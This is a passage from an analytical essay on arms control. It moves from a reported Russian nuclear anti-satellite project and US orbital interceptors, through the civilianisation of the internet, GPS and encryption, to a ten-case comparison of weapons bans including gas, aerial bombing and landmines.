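The project is the most serious test of the treaty so far, because it would use a nuclear weapon to do something that missiles aimed at cities can't. Starfish Prime damaged satellites as a side effect in 1962. A similar explosion today could disable a large share of the thousands of satellites in low orbit, which would be very hard to shoot down one by one. Russia would lose satellites too, but a country that relied on them less than its enemy might accept that. A single bomb of this kind might be all an attacker needed, whereas in 1966 Johnson's officials could dismiss a single bomb in orbit as militarily unimportant.

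Under the American reading of 1967, Russia could develop the weapon and even fly the spacecraft without a warhead. It would break Article IV only when it put a nuclear warhead into orbit, and other countries might not be able to tell if it had.

Experts from several countries discussed this problem in Geneva in May 2026. The Secure World Foundation, which helped organize the meeting, says one difficulty is telling a nuclear weapon from a legitimate nuclear power source. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* says that only a few countries have advanced systems for tracking objects in orbit, and that tracking alone cannot show whether an object complies. It suggests that the most promising approach may be for states to develop common practices, such as declarations about their satellites, without reopening the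 treaty. Declarations might reassure governments about honest states, but a state hiding a bomb could make a false one.

### American interceptors in orbit

The United States is planning weapons in orbit that Article IV allows. Golden Dome, the missile defence system that President Trump ordered in 2025, is supposed to include interceptors that would attack enemy missiles from space. The system would need a vast constellation that does not yet exist (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). The number is large partly because satellites in low orbit keep moving, so only a few would be close enough to a launch at any moment.

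By August 2026 the programme had moved beyond studies. Twelve contenders to build the interceptors had passed the first of four milestones (Edwards, *Gen. Guetlein*, 2026), and flight demonstrations were planned for 2027 (Jamison, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*, 2026). The first large-scale tests of Golden Dome covered software and command systems (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). Other parts of the system are military but not weapons, such as the 36 missile-tracking satellites for which the Pentagon's Space Development Agency announced deals worth up to $1.75 billion in July (Dinner, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*, 2026).

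The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States from basing missile defences in space, including interceptors in orbit, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. The withdrawal shows that a limit on space weapons can disappear when a powerful country decides that the treaty containing it is too restrictive. It doesn't show that orbital interceptors had already become attractive, because the United States withdrew mainly to build defences on the ground. The withdrawal still supports the structural view more strongly than the long survival of Article IV does, since nobody had much use for the weapons that Article IV forbade.

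Barentine (2026) argues in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* that the institutions of the Cold War no longer serve their purpose in space. This is too harsh on the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons, which still gives other countries a clear rule to hold Russia to. But the treaty was never meant to stop conventional weapons in orbit, and these legal weapons may give an enemy a reason to break the ban. If the United States fills low orbit with thousands of interceptors, a nuclear explosion could be the cheapest way to remove them.

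## Does commercial value loosen military control? The internet and satellite navigation

Governments limited weapons in space by treaty, but no treaty required the Pentagon to give civilians its computer network or share its navigation satellites. Commercial demand for both systems grew, and officials gradually let civilians use them. The armed forces gave up very little, because they built their own network and kept control of the satellites. Commercial value loosened military control over who could use these systems, and civilians now run the internet, but neither system became less useful in war.

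### The Pentagon's research network

In 1969 the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, began linking its contractors' computers in a network called the ARPANET. It used packet switching, which cuts a message into pieces, sends each piece by any open route and reassembles them at the other end.

Historians disagree about how military this project was. Rosenzweig (1998), in *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers*, compared two accounts of its origin. One begins in 1964 with Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, who worked out how a communications network could keep running after a nuclear attack. The other begins in 1966 with Bob Taylor, a DARPA official who was tired of needing three terminals to reach three distant computers and asked for money to connect them. Taylor's request got the project funded, but Larry Roberts, who oversaw the design, later said he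 had used all of Baran's concepts.

The work became more military in the 1970s. Congress and the White House were pressing DARPA to tie its research to military needs, so the agency built packet networks that ran over radio and satellite links. Connecting these to the ARPANET required a common set of rules, and in 1974 Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn designed the protocol that became TCP/IP, which the internet still uses.

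The network's timing was lucky, because one argument for building it was that contractors could share expensive computers. Abbate (2001), in *Government, Business, and the Making of the Internet*, points out that computers were getting cheaper so fast that within a few years DARPA might have saved money by buying more of them instead. Saving money was only one of the goals, and Abbate thinks it probably mattered more to the project's sponsors in Congress than to the people who worked on the network.

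In the early 1970s DARPA also offered to give the ARPANET to AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, but AT&T turned it down. The Defense Communications Agency, which handled the armed forces' communications, took over the network in 1975. This tied the network more closely to military operations, and only later did it move away from them.

### The split of 1983

By the early 1980s military bases and universities were both using the ARPANET. The Pentagon had been planning a separate data network for the armed forces, AUTODIN II, but cancelled it in 1982 and decided to build on the ARPANET's technology instead. Colonel Heidi Heiden, the officer in charge of the resulting Defense Data Network, announced in a letter of 30 March 1983 that the armed forces would get their own network, MILNET (Heiden, 1983, *DoD Network Newsletter No. 23*). Heiden gave two reasons for the split.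 It would protect military computers better, and it would return the ARPANET to its original purpose as "a small experimental research network". Heiden did not mention commerce or civilian control in the letter.

Telephone companies could need more than a year to deliver the new circuits for separating the cables. Engineers would therefore start by dividing the network in software on 4 October, according to the Network Information Center's *DDN Newsletter No. 27* (1983). Computers on one side could then no longer connect directly to those on the other. "Mail bridges" would carry email between the two sides and, for approved military computers, other traffic as well. A computer needed a complete version of TCP/IP to use the bridges, and the newsletter said there could be no exemptions. NetForecast's *Fortieth anniversary of an internet milestone*, by the military network's system architect,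 confirms that the split happened on that day and left a much smaller ARPANET.

The Pentagon could have kept a single network and shut out most of the universities. Once it had MILNET, it had little reason to, because students and professors on the ARPANET no longer endangered military traffic. Crootof found that weapons bans do better when armies have another way to do the same job. Having a substitute seems to have made it easier for the Pentagon to give up control of the ARPANET, too.

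The Defense Department also helped the civilian internet by adopting TCP/IP. It made the protocol a standard for its own operations in 1980 and released it to the public, which Rosenzweig finds surprising for such a secretive organization. If the department had stuck with AUTODIN II, TCP/IP would have lost its most important customer.

### From research to commerce

DARPA let only its contractors and a few others use the ARPANET. Researchers who couldn't get access started their own networks, such as CSNET for computer science departments (Greenstein 2011, *Nurturing the Accumulation of Innovations*). By 1985, DARPA was worried about security and didn't want to support all the civilians who wanted to join, so it handed part of the network to the National Science Foundation (NSF).

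The NSF then chose TCP/IP, which no company owned, for its own network, NSFNET. It could have chosen a computer manufacturer's system, and European telephone companies were promoting a rival standard called X.25. From 1990, even the American government told its agencies to buy equipment that supported OSI, a different set of international standards that many experts expected to win. Abbate thinks no company came to dominate networking partly because users preferred standards that nobody owned.

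NSFNET grew from about 2,000 computers in 1986 to more than two million by 1993, by the NSF's count. But its rules allowed only traffic that supported research and education. Lexis, a legal database, could serve law students over the NSF's backbone but not a computer company's lawyers. This restriction encouraged businesses to build backbones without such rules, and in 1991 three of these businesses agreed to connect their networks.

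Officials could choose among at least three futures for the internet. Abbate (2010), in *Privatizing the Internet*, says that scientists wanted a purely academic network, politicians such as Al Gore wanted a broader national network for research and education, and companies wanted to sell access. A private monopoly was a fourth possibility, because the NSF's contractors had set up an organization that ran the government's backbone and sold commercial service over the same equipment. Competitors complained that this was unfair.

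The House Subcommittee on Science's *Management of NSF Network* (1992), testimony from a hearing that March, shows that the question was still open. Nico Habermann of the NSF argued that the government should stay involved because research could make networks at least a hundred times more capable. An association of network operators asked the NSF to hire at least two competing companies to connect the regional networks. Later that year Congress let the NSF carry commercial traffic.

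Stephen Wolff, who ran NSFNET, had already concluded that there was no technical reason for the government to be the only operator. His staff had helped introduce a way of routing data across several backbones instead of one. Greenstein concludes that such a transfer doesn't necessarily happen just because companies are ready, and that officials have to notice the opportunity and may have to push for it. The NSF switched off its backbone at midnight on 30 April 1995 (NSF, 1995). The armed forces had almost no part in this decision.

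### The fight over names and addresses

Private companies could carry the traffic, but someone still had to make sure that no two computers had the same address. According to NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), a Commerce Department policy statement, Jon Postel began keeping the list of names and addresses as a graduate student in Los Angeles and was still allocating addresses in 1998 under a contract with DARPA. A Pentagon agency was therefore still paying for one of the internet's central functions fifteen years after the military moved to its own network.

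NTIA listed the pressures for change, none of which had to do with defence. Only one company registered names ending in .com, trademark owners were in disputes with people who had registered their brands as domain names, and a growing share of users lived outside the United States. It also seemed less and less appropriate for research agencies to fund and direct a commercial medium.

An international committee had proposed a different solution in 1997. Under this plan, competing registrars would have shared seven new endings like .com, and the UN's intellectual property agency would have helped settle disputes. The plan failed because businesses and others felt that engineers had dominated the process. Postel also had more power than his contract suggested. In January 1998 he asked operators of the root servers, the computers that hold the master list of endings, to take their data from his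 machine instead of the official one. Most of those he asked did so, until a White House adviser told him to reverse the change.

The Clinton administration settled on a new non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which started work in late 1998. ICANN coordinates the master list of endings such as .com and .uk, the blocks of numerical addresses that go to regional registries, and the code numbers that protocols use. It does not carry traffic or decide what people may publish. The Commerce Department kept a supervisory role. Froomkin argued in *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* that this arrangement was illegal because the government was using a private body to get around the rules that normally bind an agency making policy.

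The supervision lasted 18 years. After Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed in 2013 how much internet traffic the agency was collecting, ICANN and other technical bodies called for faster steps towards global oversight. In March 2014 NTIA asked ICANN to organize a replacement for NTIA's role, but ruled out any plan that put governments in charge. Russia and China wanted a larger role for governments, while some Republicans in Congress wanted to keep the American contract. Four states sued to block the transfer in the contract's last days, but a federal judge refused to stop it.

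The contract expired at the end of September 2016. ICANN promised users that they would notice no difference, and Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016) reports that an ICANN affiliate took over the technical work. ICANN is still a California corporation, subject to American law. American spying probably sped up the end of American supervision, although the spying had never depended on the contract.

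### Satellite navigation

GPS is a military system that civilians depend on but have not taken over. Its first satellites, launched in 1978, broadcast an encrypted signal for armed forces and an open, less precise one that anybody could receive. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. About two weeks later the White House said civilian aircraft could use GPS once the system was ready.

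The open signal was already in the design of GPS when President Reagan made this announcement, though many accounts credit him with opening the system to the public. The full set of satellites was still about ten years away. GPS might not have saved the airliner. The plane had three navigation systems on board, and investigators later concluded that the crew had left the autopilot holding a fixed compass heading instead of following them. The announcement mattered more as a promise. Officials in Washington had discussed charging civilians for the signal, and after the announcement it was much more awkward to charge for it or withdraw it.

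Tests then showed that the open signal could locate a receiver to within 20 or 30 metres, when the designers had expected about 100. In 1990 the Pentagon began adding deliberate errors to the signal, a practice it called selective availability, to reduce civilian accuracy to about 100 metres. It had to stop within months because American troops in the Gulf had far too few military receivers and their commanders were buying thousands of commercial ones. It resumed the practice in 1991, after the war.

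By then civilians were learning to remove the errors. A receiver at a known location can calculate the current error and broadcast a correction to others nearby. The US Coast Guard built a network of such stations for ships, correcting errors that the US military was adding deliberately. In 1995 a panel of the National Research Council recommended that the military stop adding them. President Clinton promised in 1996 to end the practice within ten years, and on 1 May 2000 he announced that it would stop that night.

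Clinton could have waited until 2006 to stop degrading the GPS signal, but the degradation was hurting a growing American industry and gave Europe a good argument for building Galileo, its own civilian-run system. Clinton also said that the armed forces had shown they could deny the signal in a particular region. The Pentagon was therefore giving up a tool that no longer worked very well, and it already had a better one. In 2007 it decided to buy new satellites that could not degrade the signal, which made Clinton's decision hard to reverse.

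### Encryption controls

The relaxation of American encryption controls hurt the security agencies more. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could usually export only weak versions that the NSA could break. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls but given the government a key to decrypt them.

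Almost nobody bought it. Software companies warned that foreign competitors would take their customers, and programmers had already put strong encryption on the internet for free. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own code, persuaded several judges that the controls violated his freedom of speech. In 1996 the government moved commercial encryption off the munitions list, and in January 2000 it let companies export most products with strong encryption after a single review.

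The NSA valued what it lost here, so the case is better evidence for the power of commerce than MILNET or selective availability is. But documents that Snowden leaked describe the agency's efforts to get around encryption by weakening standards and persuading companies to leave openings in their products. The controls had also become difficult to enforce, since anyone could download the software abroad. In a structural explanation, this would matter more than Bernstein's lawsuit.

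### Commercial demand and the people who acted on it

Civilian computer networks would almost certainly have appeared without Wolff, Postel or Heiden. Britain, France and Canada built packet networks in the 1970s, and an American company, Telenet, began selling the service in 1975. The Soviet Union did not get its planned national network, OGAS, because a committee rejected the plan and there was no market through which others could build one. This supports the structural view. Data networks were useful to so many people that the armed forces could not have kept the technology to themselves for long, and they had little reason to try.

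Particular people decided what kind of network the internet would be. According to the summary of Greenstein's *How the Internet Became Commercial* (2016), commercialization was "by no means a foregone conclusion at its outset". That claim is convincing if it refers to the internet as it now exists, with open protocols, many competing providers and a non-profit in charge of addresses. In 1980, separate national networks run by telephone monopolies were quite possible. They would have been just as civilian, so we can learn little from these decisions about whether the technology could have stayed military.

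The internet's open design was a choice, though it is usually counted as a structural cause because anyone could connect to a TCP/IP network without asking the Pentagon or paying a licence fee. DARPA's managers protected researchers from short-term military demands, and the department published the results. Greenstein quotes Kahn's remark that the agency "would never have funded a computer network in order to facilitate e-mail". After thousands of institutions had installed TCP/IP, closing it again would have been very hard. Early choices by a few officials thus became part of the structure that later officials had to work with, as the Soviet and American decisions to put missiles in silos had done for arms control.

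The comparison with GPS suggests another reason why civilians took over the internet. A network can be split, so the armed forces could have their own at a reasonable price while private companies built more backbones and charged people to use them. A constellation of navigation satellites is expensive and covers the whole world at once, and its signal is free, so no company could easily make money by running it. Europe tried to get private investors to share the cost of Galileo, but the plan collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers paid instead. Commercial value probably moves control to civilians only when they can run the system at a profit and the armed forces can get what they need elsewhere. Otherwise, it gives civilians better access to a system that the armed forces still operate.

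### What the armed forces kept

The internet did not escape military use in the sense that armed forces stopped using it. Even the split of 1983 was incomplete. In November 1993 the Pentagon announced that it would separate its data network from the internet, and Fred Baker (1993), a network engineer, asked on a mailing list what that could mean, since the two had supposedly separated ten years earlier. The American armed forces still use TCP/IP on their own networks, and their unclassified network connects to the public internet through guarded gateways. Abbate notes that the company that built the ARPANET later built a series of networks for military intelligence agencies.

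Commercial growth also made the internet far more valuable to those intelligence agencies, because a network full of civilians gave them much more to collect than a few hundred research computers had. Under one programme that Snowden revealed, the NSA obtained emails and other data from large American internet companies. Under another, it copied traffic from the cables that carry the internet's long-distance connections. Both programmes relied on private firms that the law compelled to help.

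Armed forces then began to treat networks as a place to fight. In 2009 the United States ordered the creation of Cyber Command, which shares a headquarters and a commander with the NSA. Cyber Command became a full combatant command in 2018. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. The United States and Israel probably made it, though neither has officially said so. On the morning Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it attacked a commercial satellite internet service that Ukraine's armed forces used. The attack also cut off remote control of thousands of wind turbines in Germany.

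Militarization therefore never stopped, and weaponization came after the handover to civilians. The armed forces did lose the power to decide who could connect and what the network was for, but they hadn't wanted it very much. The civilian internet also gave them cheaper equipment, more information and more targets.

GPS has an even clearer military role. American forces used GPS-guided bombs in Kosovo in 1999, a year before civilians got the undegraded signal. The US Space Force now runs the satellites, and military users have encrypted signals that are harder to jam or fake, which civilians can't use. Washington offered GPS to civilians after Flight 007 in 1983 to make flying safer, but armies fighting in and around Ukraine now jam satellite navigation to stop drones, and airliners in the region regularly lose the signal. In December 2024, the crew of an Azerbaijani airliner reported that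 they had lost GPS near Grozny. Russian air defences then damaged the plane, and 38 people died when it crashed.

### Internet governance and cyber talks in 2026

The civilian institutions have lasted. ICANN still coordinates names and addresses ten years after its contract with the US government ended, although some governments would prefer a UN body to do it. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly finished a review of the past twenty years of internet policy and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. Governments, companies and campaign groups meet there as equals, but the forum can't make binding rules, so the review didn't change ICANN's role.

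Talks about what states may do to each other's networks have moved more slowly. In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including Russia and the United States, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. One is that states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public in another country. About five months later, hackers cut off electricity to some 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

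In July 2025 all UN members agreed to replace their temporary working groups with the Global Mechanism, a permanent body that decides by consensus, and scheduled its first meetings for 2026. Russia wants a new treaty, while the United States and its allies have long argued that states should first follow existing law and norms. Neither side has a workable plan for inspections, as Vaynman and Volpe would expect for a technology in their "dead zone". The existing norms cover what states do rather than what they possess, and enforcing even those depends on identifying the attacker.

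## Testing both views on failed bans and other cases

The UN talks on cyber operations may never produce a binding rule, which would be a common result when governments try to limit a technology they find useful. The five main cases all ended in some kind of restraint or civilian control, so they leave out such failures. Five more cases help correct for this. The ban on bombing from the air failed, the ban on poison gas failed and later recovered, and the ban on landmines is now losing members. Governments banned weather modification after one of them used it in war, and they abandoned radiological weapons without any ban.

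### Bombing from the air

In 1899 the delegates at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. They feared that balloons would cross the battle lines and bomb undefended cities. Scharre and Lamberth point out that nobody thought a balloon's bomb would cause more suffering than a cannon shell. The delegates set a time limit because they expected someone to build a more accurate airship soon.

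By the second Hague conference, in 1907, the ban had expired and the Wright brothers had flown. The conference renewed the ban, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia never ratified the renewal. According to Watts, the renewed ban is technically still in force, although it did little to restrain bombing in later wars. The delegates also prohibited attacks by any means on undefended towns. In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya, the first bombing from an aeroplane.

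Within weeks of the start of the First World War, a German airship bombed Liège in Belgium and killed nine civilians. German airships and aeroplanes later raided Britain 78 times and killed about 1,400 people. The raids achieved little militarily, but they convinced British air commanders that bombing could break a nation's morale. This made bombing more attractive to planners before anyone had shown that it worked. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force, claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times the physical damage.

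Governments tried twice more to restrict bombing between the wars. In 1923 a group of lawyers drafted rules against bombing civilians to terrorize them, but no government adopted them. In 1932 the United States proposed abolishing bombers. Some delegates objected that a country could convert its airliners into bombers, and this dual-use problem helped to defeat the plan.

Early in the Second World War, Hitler refrained from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to retaliate. Then German crews hit central London by mistake, Britain struck back, and the restraint ended. Partial bans are usually vulnerable in this way because the people being bombed can't tell a navigation error from a change of policy.

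### Poison gas

The 1899 conference also banned shells designed to spread poisonous gas. Armies that turned to gas in 1914 didn't yet know whether it worked. French troops tried tear gas grenades that August and found that the gas dispersed too quickly in the open. Germany fired 3,000 shells containing an irritant at British troops in October and 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian troops in January 1915. Neither attack had any effect, and the cold turned the gas to liquid in the second. Germany kept trying, partly because it feared that France would develop a better gas first.

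On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let 170 tons of chlorine drift towards the French lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops, and the survivors fled. But the German infantry was reluctant to advance into the gas and failed to exploit the gap.

The warring powers went on to fire 66 million gas shells. Scharre and Lamberth put the deaths from gas at about 90,000, less than one per cent of all deaths in the war. In 1925 governments again banned the use of gas, though many declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used it first. By the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but hardly used any of it in battle. Japan did use gas against China, which had none.

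The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned making and storing chemical weapons, and required international inspections. By 2022 inspectors had verified the destruction of 99 per cent of declared stocks. The ban did not stop Syria, which used gas both before and after it joined.

Scharre and Lamberth think the main difference between the two world wars was that by 1939 governments knew gas wouldn't decide a battle. In 1915 they were desperate to break a stalemate and thought gas might do it. Uncertainty about what gas could do had made the 1899 ban easier to agree on, but it also gave armies a reason to break the ban.

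### Landmines

An anti-personnel landmine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close. The CCW's original 1980 rules let armies use mines but were meant to keep them away from civilians. Many armies ignored these rules, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. In 1992, six campaign groups from several countries launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

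Only 14 states supported a complete ban at the CCW conference of 1995. Because any member could block a decision there, the campaigners and these states began planning another way to get a ban. In October 1996 Canada challenged governments to return the following year and negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. It bans the production, storage, transfer and use of anti-personnel mines but allows mines designed to destroy vehicles. Its members have since got rid of more than 53 million mines.

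Scharre and Lamberth suggest that after the Cold War many governments felt they were giving up weapons they weren't using anyway. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, did not join the ban on antipersonnel mines until 2012. In 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, Finland and Ukraine suggested they might leave, but neither did so then.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led some members of the Mine Ban Treaty to reconsider it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they would withdraw (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Poland was the last of the five to leave, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make new mines. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members replied that the treaty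 doesn't allow suspension.

The United States never joined, but it largely followed the norm for about two decades. Abramson notes that it made no new mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It then gave mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy that would let American commanders use them anywhere in the world.

These decisions do not explain the recent rise in casualties. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the increase to Myanmar and Syria, neither of which belonged to the treaty.

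### Weather modification

From 1967 to 1972 the United States secretly seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the routes through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the south. Aircraft flew more than 2,600 missions, releasing chemicals that were supposed to prolong the monsoon and turn the roads to mud. Journalists exposed the programme in 1971 and 1972, and Senator Claiborne Pell pressed the Pentagon for an explanation. Officials told Pell's subcommittee in 1974 that the results had been limited and impossible to verify, because nobody could tell how much rain would have fallen anyway.

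In 1972 the American government renounced using the environment as a weapon, and the Senate later called for a treaty. The resulting Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 bans hostile techniques that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". A small rainmaking operation might therefore still be legal. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but there are no routine inspections.

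No army is known to have broken the ban. Scharre and Lamberth count it as a success against a weapon that would "undoubtedly have military value". Some future technique may have that value, but the Vietnam programme gave planners in the 1970s little reason to expect it. Pell and the journalists are probably the reason there was a treaty, since a government that quietly lost interest in cloud seeding would not have needed to sign one.

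### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In May 1941 the idea appeared both in a science fiction story by Robert Heinlein and in an American government report on uranium. *Death Dust*, a comparative history by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, traces programmes in the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Iraq, and a probable one in Egypt. At least three of these countries tested such weapons, but there is no evidence that any country deployed them.

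One obstacle was radioactive decay. Material for battlefield use had to emit penetrating radiation and have a half-life (the time it takes to lose half its radioactivity) of between several weeks and about a year. Material with a shorter half-life would decay too quickly in storage, while material with a longer one releases its radiation more slowly. The Americans chose tantalum-182, which has a half-life of about four months. They would have had to keep replacing their stock, but they were using their reactors to make plutonium for nuclear bombs.

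Three of the historians also explained, in an interview with Kaplan in *Death Dust*, that officials came to see the weapons as inferior to chemical and nuclear ones. American intelligence knew little about the Soviet programme, so there was less pressure to compete. The Soviet programme had faded by 1958, after its senior supporters were gone.

Bidgood, Meyer and Potter, in *It's time to prohibit radiological weapons*, call the outcome "by no means preordained". They may be right about the timing, since better intelligence could have kept the American programme going for a few more years. But the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had very different governments, and all dropped the weapon within about a decade of one another, after acquiring nuclear bombs. That is what the structural view predicts. Potter and colleagues are more cautious and conclude that no single theory explains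 all five programmes.

The superpowers proposed a treaty banning radiological weapons in 1979. It failed because governments disagreed about definitions and about whether to ban attacks on nuclear facilities, a dispute that became more urgent when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The UN General Assembly (2023) called on states not to develop or use such weapons and urged negotiations on a ban.

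### The ten cases compared

In the table, military utility is how useful planners at the time thought the technology was, and observability is how easily rivals could detect a violation. The last column gives the view each case supports and the main reason to doubt that conclusion.

| Case | Military utility as judged at the time | Observability | Decisive person or campaign | Outcome | Later history | View favoured, and main doubt |
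|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Low for a nuclear power, though the Joint Chiefs disagreed | Poor | Nixon and Laird, with Meselson's help | US renunciation in 1969, treaty in 1972 | Huge secret Soviet programme; no known US return to offensive work | Split; Army trials suggested that the weapons worked |
| Blinding lasers | Low among senior officials, higher in the Army and Marines | Poor, because legality depends on design purpose | Sweden and Perry | Ban in 1995, before wide deployment | No well-documented breach | Contingent; the weapon may have had too few supporters to survive anyway |
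| Antarctica | Low, but perhaps higher later | Good | Eisenhower and Dulles | Ban on bases and weapons tests in 1959 | Ban still in force; suspicion about satellite stations | Structural; Dulles wanted a treaty because the value might rise |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Low compared with missiles | Good for a large force, poor for one bomb | Kennedy | UN resolution in 1963, treaty in 1967 | No known breach; reported Russian project | Structural; Kennedy had to drop the demand for inspections |
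| Internet and satellite navigation | High, but the armed forces kept what they needed | Not relevant, as there was no arms agreement | None for civilian access; several officials shaped its form | Civilian internet, shared GPS | Growing military use of both | Structural; neither technology really escaped military use |
| Bombing from the air | Low in 1899, rising by 1907 | Good for attacks, poor for convertible airliners | None | Temporary ban, then a renewal that major powers ignored | Mass bombing of cities | Structural; the first ban was never meant to be permanent |
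| Poison gas | Unknown in 1899, limited by 1925 | Good for use, poor for secret stocks | No one person; revulsion after the war | Bans in 1899, 1925 and 1993 | Mostly effective since 1925, with serious breaches | Split; experts disagree about how useful gas is |
| Landmines | Low for many signatories, high for some armies | Good for use, poor for hidden stocks | The campaign groups and Canada | Ban in 1997 | Five exits in 2025 and 2026 | Split; the value of mines is disputed |
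| Weather modification | Limited and uncertain | Poor | Pell and the journalists | Treaty in 1977 | No known breach | Structural; later techniques might be more useful |
| Radiological weapons | Promising in the 1940s, low by the late 1950s | Poor | Soviet supporters, until they were gone | Abandonment without a treaty | No known deployment | Structural; faulty intelligence may have prevented a race |

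Six rows favour the structural view, one favours the contingent view and three are split. This count is less informative than it looks because most of the verdicts depend on the entry for military utility.

### How a different judgement of utility changes the verdict

Landmines are the clearest case. Human Rights Watch argues in *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) that the five countries that left the 1997 treaty did so mainly to show that they were determined to defend themselves, and that mines may harm their own citizens more than an enemy. If mines are nearly useless militarily, the ban fits the structural view, because its members gave up little. But then military need can't explain the withdrawals, and the best explanation is political signalling, which fits the contingent view.

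Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs (2025), in *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, says instead that the country left because of its "defence needs". If mines have always been valuable to Finland, both verdicts are reversed. In that case, campaigners prevailed over military interest when Finland joined in 2012, and its withdrawal was the return to self-interest that the structural view predicts.

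More likely, the value of mines changed. Mines can slow an advancing army, and a Russian invasion seemed remote to most European governments in 1997 but much less so after 2022. If so, the structural view explains why most European governments joined the treaty and why five later left, while the campaign explains why there was a treaty to join in 1997. Signalling may also have contributed, but it doesn't explain why three of the five plan to manufacture mines.

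Which view poison gas supports depends on how useful it would have been in the Second World War. Britain's plans suggest that it was not very useful against soldiers with masks. If Germany had invaded, Britain intended to use ordinary bombs on the beaches and save gas for captured ports, where dockworkers would have had less protection. If gas was that weak against a modern army, the major powers gave up little by not using it on each other.

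If gas was instead valuable because it would have forced the enemy to fight in masks, then the major powers gave up a real advantage by not using it, and a norm could explain why. Fear of retaliation could also explain it, and Japan's use of gas on an enemy that had no gas suggests that fear mattered more. The United States also considered using gas in its planned invasion of Japan, so the norm had not ruled it out. Even if gas was very useful, then, this case only partly supports the contingent view.

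### What ten cases can show

Ten cases are enough to refute a claim that something always happens. The ban on bombing failed even though everyone could see a bombed city, so observability does not guarantee success. It isn't necessary for agreement either, since states banned germ weapons, blinding lasers and weather modification with little or no verification. Radiological weapons show that a treaty isn't always needed. The landmine campaign persuaded well over a hundred governments, but some later withdrew.

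No state in the ten cases gave up a weapon that its planners rated highly and couldn't replace, and then kept to that decision for decades under a serious threat. This supports the structural view, but it may only reflect which cases were chosen. The table leaves out nuclear disarmament and the failed limits on submarines, which would probably add to the structural total. Some of the roughly 160 candidates Maas has collected might add to the contingent total.

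The table can't show how often restraint occurs or how much each factor contributes. Even if utility, observability and campaign strength are each rated only high or low, there are eight possible combinations, and most of the ten cases involve low or doubtful utility. The cases are also not independent, since the bans on balloon bombing and gas shells came from the same conference in 1899, and the 1925 protocol covers both gas and germ warfare.

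Anyone filling in the table may also rate a weapon as less useful because armies gave it up, a shortcut Maas warned about. This risk is lower for the gas and bombing cases, because the change in military opinion is well documented.

### When the threat grows

Only some rules have survived a sharp rise in danger. The ban on gas shells lasted only months into the First World War. But the 1925 ban on gas held between the major powers in Europe even when some of them faced conquest, and the United States did not go back to germ weapons when it learned about the Soviet programme. Whether a rule survives seems to depend on whether officials think the banned weapon would help against the new danger. Finland's government thought mines would help stop an invasion, whereas the powers of 1939 expected gas to bring retaliation without winning battles.

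A greater threat doesn't determine how a country responds, though. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the landmine treaty. Its border is short and in the far north, so it may need mines less than Finland does, but its government still had a choice. The treaty may also have delayed other countries' withdrawals. Finland, for example, waited 11 years after it first suggested leaving.

One of the treaty's rules may have encouraged countries to leave before a war. A withdrawal takes effect only after six months, and a country can't complete one while it is fighting. The rule was meant to stop governments from abandoning the ban when they were most tempted to use mines. But it also means that a government expecting an invasion has to leave early or risk having to break the treaty later, as Ukraine has done.

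### Whether failed rules shape later ones

Defenders of early bans reply that a rule can fail in one war and still influence the next treaty, and the bombing rules provide some evidence for this. When France carried out its first large raid on German factories in 1915, it justified the attack by saying the factories made poison gas, so it evidently thought it needed an excuse. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated the unratified rules of 1923 as customary law when it judged the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Governments agreed on detailed rules for air attacks on land targets in 1977. By then bombers had destroyed dozens of cities, and those attacks may have influenced the new rules more than the old drafts did.

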